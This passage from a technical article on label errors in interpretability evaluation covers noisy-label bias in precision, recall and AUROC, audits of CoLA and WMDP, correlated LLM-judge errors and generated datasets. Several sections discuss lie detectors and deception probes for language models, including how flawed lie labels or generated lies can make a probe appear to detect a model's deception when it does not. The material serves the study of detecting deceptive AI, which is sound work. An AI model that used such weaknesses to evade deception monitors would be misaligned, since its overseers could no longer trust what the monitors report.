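| 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Labeling errors affect rare concepts most because nearly all the texts are negatives, so even a 1% error rate on negatives produces many wrong labels. In the bottom row, 10,000 texts contain ten real positives. The annotators find eight of them and wrongly label about 100 other texts as positive.

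Recall and AUROC depend on how common the concept is only when some labels are wrong. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same for recall and several other measures. In medicine, *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that an imperfect reference standard (the test that decides who counts as ill) biases measured sensitivity (recall) more when the disease is rarer.

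Building a balanced test set from the same labels doesn't help. If a researcher draws equal numbers of labelled positives and negatives from the texts in the bottom row, about 93% of the positives are still wrong, and the perfect latent's AUROC is still 0.54.

Similar formulas work for an imperfect latent, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. If its true precision is $p$, its true recall is $r$ and it fires on a share $f$ of real negatives, then

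$$\text{measured precision} = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad \text{measured recall} = \beta r + (1-\beta) f,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of positive labels that are correct. In the example with 200 positives, a latent with a true precision of 0.75 and a true recall of 0.60 would score 0.60 and 0.37. Anyone who knew the error rates could work backwards to the true values. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive conversions of this kind. The difficulty is that researchers seldom know the error rates.

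### When errors change the ranking

Researchers who only want to know which of two latents is better may not mind if both scores are too low. For AUROC this attitude is often reasonable. Applied to labelled positives and negatives, a result from Jain and colleagues gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\beta - \alpha)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of negative labels that should be positive. As long as $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, class-dependent errors shrink every latent's lead over chance by the same factor, so the order stays the same. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) uses a related result to justify training classifiers on wrong labels.

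F1 does not have this property. In the example with 200 positives, suppose latent A fires on 100 positives and no negatives, while latent B fires on 160 positives and 140 negatives. A's F1 is slightly higher than B's with correct labels (0.67 to 0.64) but slightly lower with the wrong labels (0.45 to 0.46). The 98 wrongly marked texts make the concept look more common than it is, which favours the latent that fires more often.

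Reversals can be much larger when the errors are example-dependent and a latent makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose the concept is medical advice, and hurried annotators mark every text that names a medicine. They mark 160 of the 200 real positives and 98 texts that name a medicine without giving advice, so there are as many errors as before. One latent fires on all medical advice and nothing else, and another fires whenever a text names a medicine.

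| Latent | F1 with correct labels | F1 with the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on medical advice | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fires on names of medicines | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A search over many latents would choose the second one. Testing it on held-out texts wouldn't expose the mistake if the same annotators had labelled them in the same way.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new test and the reference standard make the same mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an artificial example in which the reference finds only half of all cases but has no false alarms. A new test that finds 80% of cases has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its misses are unrelated to the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results on infected people are correlated at 0.4. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic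 studies*, differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were strongly biased only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The two medical-advice latents are an extreme case of this.

A researcher who doesn't know which labels are wrong can only put bounds on the true AUROC. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for scores that predict reoffending, where the records miss some people who did reoffend. If those people tend to have high scores, the true AUROC is higher than the measured one. For white defendants, the bounds were 0.63 and 0.76 when the assumed rate of hidden reoffending was 5%. At 12%, they widened to 0.51, which is nearly useless, and 0.84, which is quite good.

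Northcutt and colleagues found signs that wrong labels can reverse the ranking of image classifiers. On ImageNet images whose original labels were wrong, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. There were too few such images to change the overall ranking, but the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images increased by 6%.

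### Flipping the training labels

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help when labels are wrong. They randomly flipped up to half of the training labels in each of their 113 datasets, in 11 steps. They compared a logistic regression on the original activations with a classifier that used 128 autoencoder latents. The latents gave no meaningful improvement on average at any level of error.

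Only the training labels were flipped, so the experiment shows how well classifiers learn from wrong labels, not what wrong labels do to a latent's score. Random flips do much less harm in training than in testing. If the classes are the same size and a share $q$ of the training labels is flipped, the difference between the average activations of the two groups shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$, but its direction stays the same, and a classifier can still find it with enough examples. In testing, more examples don't correct the score. If 20% of the labels in a balanced test set are flipped, a perfect latent has an AUROC of 0.80, and adding examples with the same error rate only makes the estimate of that 0.80 more precise.

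Elsewhere in their study, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method by its score on validation data. In this experiment the validation labels were corrupted too, so they chose the two methods in advance. Someone who uses unreliable labels to pick the best of 16,000 latents takes the risk they avoided, which is that label errors could change which one scores highest.

The experiment also covers only random flips, which are the easiest kind of label error to learn from. The test labels were only as accurate as the original datasets, at least one of which seems to contain many errors.

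### Finding errors in a grammar dataset

That dataset is CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an autoencoder with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent false alarms looked like label errors. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical.

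They later found that a logistic regression on the original activations could find such errors just as well, so this kind of check doesn't need an autoencoder. One error it found was "Susan hopes herself to sleep", which was also labeled grammatical.

The share of wrong labels was estimated by having three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and taking the majority verdict, which contradicted CoLA's label 25% of the time. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The 25% is probably too high. One of the supposed label errors is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which has unusual word order but is good English. Another of the top five sentences flagged by the latent has the same construction. The latent fired on both sentences and the models' majority rejected both, so agreement between the latent and the models doesn't establish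 that CoLA is wrong.

On the sentences where the majority verdict contradicted CoLA, the single latent did considerably better than the logistic regression, and a classifier using 128 latents fell in between. This is less impressive than it sounds because there are only two labels, so a classifier counts as correct on these sentences exactly when it disagrees with CoLA. Any classifier that fits CoLA's labels badly will therefore do well on them. Over all the sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy as CoLA's own labels, which would be 75% if the majority verdict is correct. If a latent with that overall accuracy got 60% of the disputed quarter right, it would get 20% of the other sentences wrong.

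### An audit of lie labels

Errors in one dataset can spread to others built from it. For example, Liars' Bench takes its harm-pressure choices from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. It counts a wrong answer to one of these questions as a lie if the model picked the answer marked correct in WMDP's key when it was not under pressure.

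In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues audited both datasets with a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It flagged 20% of the WMDP questions as having a wrong answer in the key, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. They acknowledge that the model may also make mistakes. They spot-checked questions by hand, found a comparably high error rate, and concluded that roughly a third of WMDP may be mislabelled.

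They then asked a helpful-only model whether it agreed with the answer key for each of Llama 3.3 70B's responses in the harm-pressure data. It disagreed for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If the labels on all of those disputed responses were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an expected AUROC of only (0.66 + 0.87)/2 = 0.765.

That is a pessimistic calculation, because a wrong answer key doesn't always make the lie label wrong. A model that sincerely believes the key's wrong answer and says something else under pressure is still lying. But a model is probably more likely to change its answer when a question is ambiguous or the key is wrong, because it is unsure. Such questions would be overrepresented among the supposed lies, which may be why disagreement is much more common there. These would be example-dependent errors, and a latent that responds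 to uncertainty could look like a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much the errors affect published results.

The method can produce better labels than these. Cooney and colleagues also audited a separate version of the dataset, which other researchers had made to study Claude Sonnet 3.7. The automated check flagged only one label as wrong, and they disagreed with that judgment. It also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

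### False alarms that may be missing annotations

A latent's apparent false alarms can also be real examples that nobody has labelled. Simon and Zou (2024) found such cases in *InterPLM*. They trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids, and compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database.

One latent fires on a single amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The exception counts as a false positive under Swiss-Prot's labels, but the region around the amino acid closely resembled the annotated examples, and another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif in that protein. A second latent similarly led to a protein that lacked an annotation for a domain called peptidase S1, which InterPro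 does record for that protein. InterPro's entries confirm that the motif or domain is somewhere in each protein, but not that it is where the latent fired. They also rely heavily on patterns in the sequence, which is ESM-2's only input, so InterPro and ESM-2 could make some of the same mistakes.

A third latent suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind other molecules. Simon and Zou had one annotated protein as evidence and no outside confirmation for the others, and they say these suggestions need further validation. They also say that false positives often indicate missing annotations, but two confirmed cases are too few to show how often.

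Gaps like these are to be expected in protein databases. As Jain and colleagues explain, an experiment that detects a protein's activity is generally conclusive, but one that detects nothing may have failed for reasons other than the activity's absence. The error rate $b$ is therefore close to zero, but $a$ may be large. If missing annotations are unrelated to the latent's misses, its measured recall is about right but its measured precision is too low. A perfect latent's measured scores would be a recall of 1.00 and a precision of $1-a$.

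Correct annotations can also lower a latent's recall if they cover a longer stretch than the latent responds to. One of Simon and Zou's latents fires on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Every firing was correct, but the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the latent's recall was only 0.011. When Simon and Zou counted the share of domains in which it fired at least once, its recall was 1.0. The same problem occurs in text if annotators highlight a whole paragraph of medical advice and the latent fires only on the words "you should take".

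### Letting a latent correct its own test set

A latent's false alarms are a sensible place to look for label errors, but correcting only those labels makes comparisons with other latents unfair. In the example with 200 positives, suppose two equally good latents each fire on 120 positives and 40 negatives, and their mistakes are unrelated. If experts recheck the first latent's false alarms and correct the labels, its measured precision rises from 0.60 to its true value of 0.75. The second latent's measured precision rises only to 0.69, because the experts corrected labels only where the first latent also fired.

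Rechecking every disagreement between a latent and the labels, including the latent's apparent misses, still doesn't catch errors that the two share. The latent that fires on names of medicines agrees with the hurried annotators about every text, so nothing would be rechecked and its F1 would stay at 1.00. Medical researchers call this kind of rechecking discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

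Medicine also offers better practices. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated disagreements between a new test and the reference and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's scores. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* compared four tests for two infections and judged each against the majority result of the other three, so that no test helped set its own standard. When the reference is known to be imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "positive agreement" instead of sensitivity. A latent's recall against doubtful labels should also be called positive agreement.

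Researchers can reasonably use a latent to choose which labels to check, as long as they use something else to decide whether those labels are wrong. For a concept in text, annotators could apply the dataset's written definition without seeing the latent's activations. The flagged texts should be mixed with others so that the annotators can't guess which answers would raise the latent's score. For a fact about a protein, a laboratory experiment could test the label. A second database is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the latent's.

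The choice of texts to recheck also matters. In the medical-advice example, careful readers could recheck all 258 texts labeled positive, which would reveal the 98 wrong labels. They could also read every other text on which either latent fires, which would reveal the 40 missed positives. After these 298 texts, both latents would have correct scores, 1.00 for the one that fires on medical advice and 0.70 for the one that fires on names of medicines.

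This works so well only because one of the two latents is perfect. Otherwise, positives that the annotators and all the latents missed would remain hidden, and every latent's recall would look too high. If the only latent fired on 120 positives and 40 negatives, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators', the same procedure would miss 16 positives and give a recall of 0.65 instead of 0.60. A random sample of the remaining texts could show how many positives are missing, but 1,000 texts would contain only one or two of them.

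## Labels produced by language models

Careful readers can recheck 298 texts for one concept, but an autoencoder has thousands of latents, each with its own description. Researchers therefore often get concept labels from a language model, either a judge model that labels existing texts or a generator that writes new texts to fit a label chosen in advance.

Labelling existing text works like this:

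1. The researcher collects texts, usually without knowing which ones contain the concept.
2. A prompt defines the concept and lists the allowed answers.
3. The judge model reads each text and returns a label, sometimes with a confidence score.
4. The researcher may drop the low-confidence labels and ask people to check a sample of the rest.

Language models typically make systematic errors when they label data. For example, a model that mislabels mentions of a medicine as medical advice will do so throughout the dataset, and other models may well make the same mistake.

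Writing text to fit a label reverses the order:

1. The researcher chooses the label, for example "gives medical advice".
2. A prompt asks the generator for texts that fit the label and for others that don't.
3. The requested label becomes the recorded label, so nobody has to read the text to assign it.
4. The researcher may filter out texts that look wrong or repetitive.

Using a language model to write positive examples solves the shortage of positives, because the researcher can generate as many as needed. However, the examples are typically overt and stereotyped. A model asked for medical advice is more likely to write "You should take ibuprofen and see a doctor" than the remark about ginger tea that the two annotators disagreed about.

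### How often judges agree with people

On many tasks, judge models now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in chatbots, used a judge to decide whether a reply showed a given violation. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges rated how unsafe models' reasoning and final answers were. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify what chatbots do with a claim when a user disagrees with them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes.

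| What the judge decided | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reply a violation? | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| Is this reasoning or answer unsafe? | kappa 0.71 to 0.74 | no higher |
| What happened to the disputed claim? | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |
| Is this conversation high-stakes? | 86.7% | 77.6% |

These figures come from small samples, 90 examples in *EUDAIMONIA* and 80 in *Chain of Risk*, so differences of a few points mean little.

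In the bottom row, GPT-4o agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This would happen if GPT-4o's labels were all correct and each person independently got 13.3% of them wrong, because two such people would agree 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of the time. But the check doesn't show how well GPT-4o labels difficult cases, because McKenzie and colleagues had already removed the conversations that it rated as borderline or was unsure about.

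Models and people can also have similar agreement rates but make different mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of ethical judgements, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The models agreed with each other more, on 91%, and based their judgements on different moral grounds from the ones people gave. Mistakes partly cancel out when several people label a text, but this is less likely when several models do.

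A judge also can't label what the text doesn't show. Al Zami and colleagues note that a judge reading the transcripts was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench but couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because it couldn't tell what the model knew.

### When the choice of judge changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and various prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

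Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. The errors were more often missed differences than false ones. However, someone who chose the model and prompt after seeing the results could have produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

Comparing two latents is a test of the same form. A researcher might ask whether a larger share of firings are correct for latent A than for latent B, and one judge's labels could show a higher share for A while another's show no difference. Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions were most often wrong when results were close to the threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate was nearly 70%. A large gap between two latents is therefore much safer to report than a small one.

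The usual signs of good labels did little to predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. The type of task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, the model's accuracy for 8% and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk. Current judges are probably more accurate than those in the study, which should lower the risk, but even the study's most accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

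Repeating the analysis with a different judge is an easy precaution. If the conclusion changes, the labels are not enough to answer the question. An unchanged conclusion could still be wrong, because both judges may have made the same mistakes.

### Why more judges add little

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

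Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A judge that confuses the same two concepts as the model under study could accept a latent's false alarms in the same way.

The loss from shared errors can be expressed as a number of independent judges. Give each judge a 1 for every example it gets wrong and a 0 for every other example, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' lists. Then $k$ judges are worth

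$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent ones, in the sense that their average error rate is as variable as that of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges chose the better of two replies in RewardBench, a standard test of judges, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences related to safety. The third row of the table is a calculation from the average accuracies.

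| | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one judge | 92% | 71% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 98% | 80% |
| Actual majority vote | 93% | 68% |
| Independent judges the three are worth | 1.41 | 1.37 |

With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (1/0.56). On PKU-SafeRLHF, the vote was less accurate than the average judge. This can happen when two judges make the same mistake and outvote a third that is right.

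Part of the correlation between the judges' mistakes may come from wrong reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake. If 3% of the RewardBench labels were wrong and all three judges disagreed with those labels, the correlation would be about 0.36 even if their other mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, whose many mistakes would hide the effect.

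*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better reference, the majority answer of 100 people. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent given each example's difficulty, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. People disagreed on many of the examples, but even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Wrong or disputed references therefore can't explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors.

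All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 examples, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the errors were false contradiction labels. A latent that fires on apparent contradictions would score too high against labels from any one of these judges or from all nine combined.

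Dawid and Skene's method for combining the votes did slightly worse than a majority vote (70.7%), probably because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the accuracy of the vote to 69.2%.

Mixing strong and weak judges is somewhat more promising. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones. On RewardBench, this raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and improved the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three judges in the table. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, the best result of any group they tried, but only about as good as the average judge of the three.

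### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

People can measure a language model judge's bias by labelling a small sample themselves, but a second judge with the same bias can't be used to measure it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many predicted ones.

Suppose a latent described as "gives medical advice" fires on 10,000 texts, and a judge marks 70% of these firings as correct. People then label 200 of the firings, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge marked 72% as correct, but people marked only 60%. The judge's figure was 12 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 12 points from 70% gives a corrected precision of 58%.

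In general, let $f$ be the judge's label (1 for a correct firing, 0 otherwise) and $Y$ the human label. With $N$ judged firings and $n$ that people have also labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - Y_j\right).$$

The correction lowers the 60% that people found to 58% because the judge approved a slightly higher share of firings in the sample than overall. The sample was therefore probably a little better than average.

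The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}} .$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the judge's labels, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Divided by 10,000, it is negligible, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. The formula assumes that the 200 firings are separate from the 10,000, but an overlap this small hardly matters. For yes-or-no labels, $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the share of the sample on which the judge and people disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias. If the judge wrongly accepted 30 of the 200 firings and wrongly rejected 6, $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is 36/200 − 0.12² = 0.166. The interval is then 58% ± 5.7 points, or about 52% to 64%.

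The judge's 12-point bias is compatible with many different numbers of disagreements, and these determine how useful its labels are:

| Judge's mistakes in the sample of 200 | Margin after correction | Margin with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 24 wrongly accepted, none wrongly rejected | ±4.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 30 wrongly accepted, 6 wrongly rejected | ±5.7 points | ±5.3 points |
| 39 wrongly accepted, 15 wrongly rejected | ±7.1 points | ±6.2 points |
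| Human labels only, ignoring the judge | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |

In the third row, the judge's labels differ from human labels so often that the simple correction gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight $\lambda$, estimated from the data. In the example, the estimate becomes $0.60 + \lambda(0.70 - 0.72)$, which is 58% when $\lambda = 1$ and 60% when $\lambda = 0$.

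Even with a tuned weight, the 10,000 judge labels in the second row narrow the interval only about as much as 125 more human labels would. According to Kohli, Dorner and colleagues proved a limit in 2025 for the related problem of measuring a model's accuracy. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

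An older method estimates how often the judge accepts correct firings and how often it rejects incorrect ones, then uses those rates to correct the 70%. With the mistakes in the second row, it gives 57% with a margin of about 9 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than this one in large samples.

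### What the correction needs

The 200 firings must be a random sample. Chen and colleagues require that whether a text gets a human label not depend on the judge's label or on what the human label would be. Suppose people label the 200 strongest firings instead, and the judge marks 95% of those as correct while people mark 93%. The correction would be only 2 points, and the estimate would be 68%. Researchers can sample some firings more heavily than others if they know the sampling probabilities and weight the labels accordingly. They also shouldn't use the same 200 labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look less biased on the sample than it is elsewhere.

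The human-labeled sample must also be large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and its software requires at least 15. A precise estimate takes many more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating the number in advance and warns that planning as if the judge's labels were correct leads to samples that are too small.

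Corrections can also make real differences harder to find. Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods for regression, which both reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for human and model labels mixed without correction.

Recall is much harder to correct than precision. Suppose the latent doesn't fire on 100,000 texts, and the judge marks 1% of them as medical advice. People label a random 1,000 of these texts. The judge marked ten of the 1,000 as positive, and people confirm five of those and find no other positives. The corrected estimate is 0.5%, or 500 positives that the latent missed, but the interval runs from about 60 to 940. If the latent also fired correctly on 500 texts, its recall could be from 0.35 to 0.89.

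Each latent also needs its own sample of human labels. A judge might overrate a latent for medical advice by 12 points and underrate one for sarcasm, so its bias on one latent is a poor guide to its bias on another. At 200 human labels per latent, an autoencoder with 16,000 latents would need 3.2 million.

Finally, the human labels must be correct. The method estimates how people would label all 10,000 firings, and its interval doesn't account for their mistakes. Suppose the annotators were also too generous, and 20 of the 120 firings they accepted only mentioned a medicine. Correct labels would have given an estimate of 48%, outside the interval of 52% to 64%. Showing annotators the judge's answers makes this worse, because they may copy its mistakes, which would shrink the correction towards zero.

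### Text written to fit a label

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to train probes to detect high-stakes conversations, and they had GPT-4o write the training data. When they simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They then tried a more careful procedure:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's pupils lose interest in a composting project.
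2. For each pair, it wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, with a set tone, length, language and style.
3. It rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. The researchers removed messages with middling stakes or low confidence, and those dominated by words that gave away the label.

This left about 8,000 messages. Giveaway words were still a concern, because a classifier that only counted words correctly classified 88.9% of the training data. "Crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" to low stakes.

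The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new messages from the same generator, but about 0.916 on six existing datasets, most of them written by people. They still did far better on these datasets than a word-counting classifier, which suggests they had learned more than a list of words. However, a probe classified one message about picking up a food order through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

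The generator's style does not explain the whole drop, because the outside datasets also included medical records and conversations with software tools, which the training data did not cover. The probes may also be worse at detecting high stakes than the 0.916 suggests, because GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets as well. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". The agreement with human annotators is some reassurance, at least for the clear cases that remained after filtering.

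Machine-written examples may also be too uniform. In Checkervarty's study, probes transferred better between kinds of conversation when a generator wrote the examples than when they came from the original datasets. For high-stakes situations, the AUROC was 0.98 on generated examples and 0.87 on original ones. For instruction-following, it was 0.80 and 0.59. Overt cues that recur across every kind of generated conversation would explain the difference, though the original examples may also be harder for other reasons.

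### How a latent can pass without detecting the concept

A latent can pass a test on generated text by detecting the generator's style. Suppose a generator writes the 100 positives and the 100 negatives are real forum posts. A latent for tidy, formal prose might fire on 90 of the positives and 10 of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.90 regardless of the concept being tested. This worry is realistic because the punctuation latent mentioned earlier could often distinguish human from AI-written text. If the same generator writes both classes in the same style, the formal-prose latent fires on about 90 of each, and its AUROC falls to 0.50.

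Using one generator for both classes doesn't help if the latent detects the concept's name or another giveaway word. A latent for the word "emergency" might fire on 80 of 100 generated high-stakes messages and 5 of 100 low-stakes ones, for a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.80. If only 15 of 100 real high-stakes messages contain the word, its recall there is 0.15. A researcher can expose such a latent by adding low-stakes messages that contain the word, such as the one about exit doors, and high-stakes messages that don't. Running a word-counting classifier on the same test is also worthwhile, since one nearly matched the best latents in *AXBENCH*.

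Matching the two classes more closely makes them only somewhat harder to tell apart from the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues based a direction on whether a model knows the answer, using questions written by Claude Opus, half of them answerable and half not. A classifier that saw only the text told the two halves apart 95% of the time. On a second set of questions, written in matched pairs, its accuracy was 86%.

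Varying the style is another remedy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four other styles produced probes that also worked on styles absent from the training data. Testing a latent on several styles would show whether its score depends on one of them.

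Annotators can read a random sample of generated texts to check whether they fit their labels, and the researcher can correct the score for those that don't. But a text can fit its label and still be unlike anything a real user would write. The correction can't account for kinds of real text missing from the generated set, because the sample contains none of them. The researcher therefore also has to test the latent on real examples, even if there are only a few.

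### Text the studied model did not write

In many generated datasets, another model writes the assistant's replies, and the model under study only reads them. Kirch and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects probes. Al Zami and colleagues summarise the result as showing that probes perform worse when trained on text that the studied model didn't write. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found that the way the data was generated affects probes much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for behaviours defined by a response's intent.

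A reply that tells someone to take ibuprofen gives medical advice no matter who wrote it, but a lie is Llama's own deception only if Llama wrote it. A latent that fires only on Llama's own deception should not fire when Llama reads a generated lie, and the test would wrongly count this as a miss. The test can therefore favour a latent that responds to any description of lying, even if every generated lie is realistic and correctly labelled.

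## Tests whose concepts come from the features being tested

Even realistic, correctly labelled texts can be an unfair test of a latent, because the concept being tested may have come from that same latent. Researchers often have a language model describe an autoencoder's latents, then test the latents on the concepts named in those descriptions. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

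### When a label is circular

A label is circular for a claim when its value depends on what the claim is about. In the forum example, annotators looked at a latent's activation before deciding whether a doubtful post gave medical advice. Those labels are circular for the claim that the latent detects medical advice. They are not circular for the claim that people give more medical advice at weekends, although they may still be wrong. A label can't be used to test a latent if the label would change when the latent behaved differently on the same text.

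Dependence in the other direction is harmless. A researcher can use some labels to choose a latent's threshold and hold out others for the test, because the labels don't depend on the latent. Similarly, a thermometer maker might use ice water and boiling water to place the marks for 0 and 100 degrees. The thermometer will be right at those two points, but comparing it with another instrument at 37 degrees could still show that it is inaccurate.

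The best defence of labels that aren't fully independent comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) discussed how to validate a test of something like intelligence, which no single observation can measure definitively. Binet's intelligence test first gained acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By the 1950s, when a child scored high but the teachers thought the child was stupid, psychologists usually trusted the test. Cronbach and Meehl thought this could be reasonable, because there can be good reason to trust a measure that fits into a network of predictions, as long as some of those predictions are about things that can be observed.

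There is no definitive record of deception, so it is reasonable to start with a description based on a latent's activations and revise it, provided that later evidence could count against it. Labels from people who have never seen the latent's activations could provide such evidence, but labels derived from the latent itself could not. There is a similar worry about using a model's own statements to test claims about what it believes.

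### Scoring a description

The most common automated test of a description works like this:

1. One language model, the explainer, sees texts on which the latent fires and writes the description.
2. The researcher sets aside other texts, some on which the latent fires and some on which it doesn't.
3. A second model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts where the latent fires in these texts.
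4. The researcher compares the predictions with the latent's recorded activity.

There are three main versions, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, define as follows:

| Version | What the scorer predicts | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in a text | AUROC |
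| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description | AUROC |

Paulo and colleagues found that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

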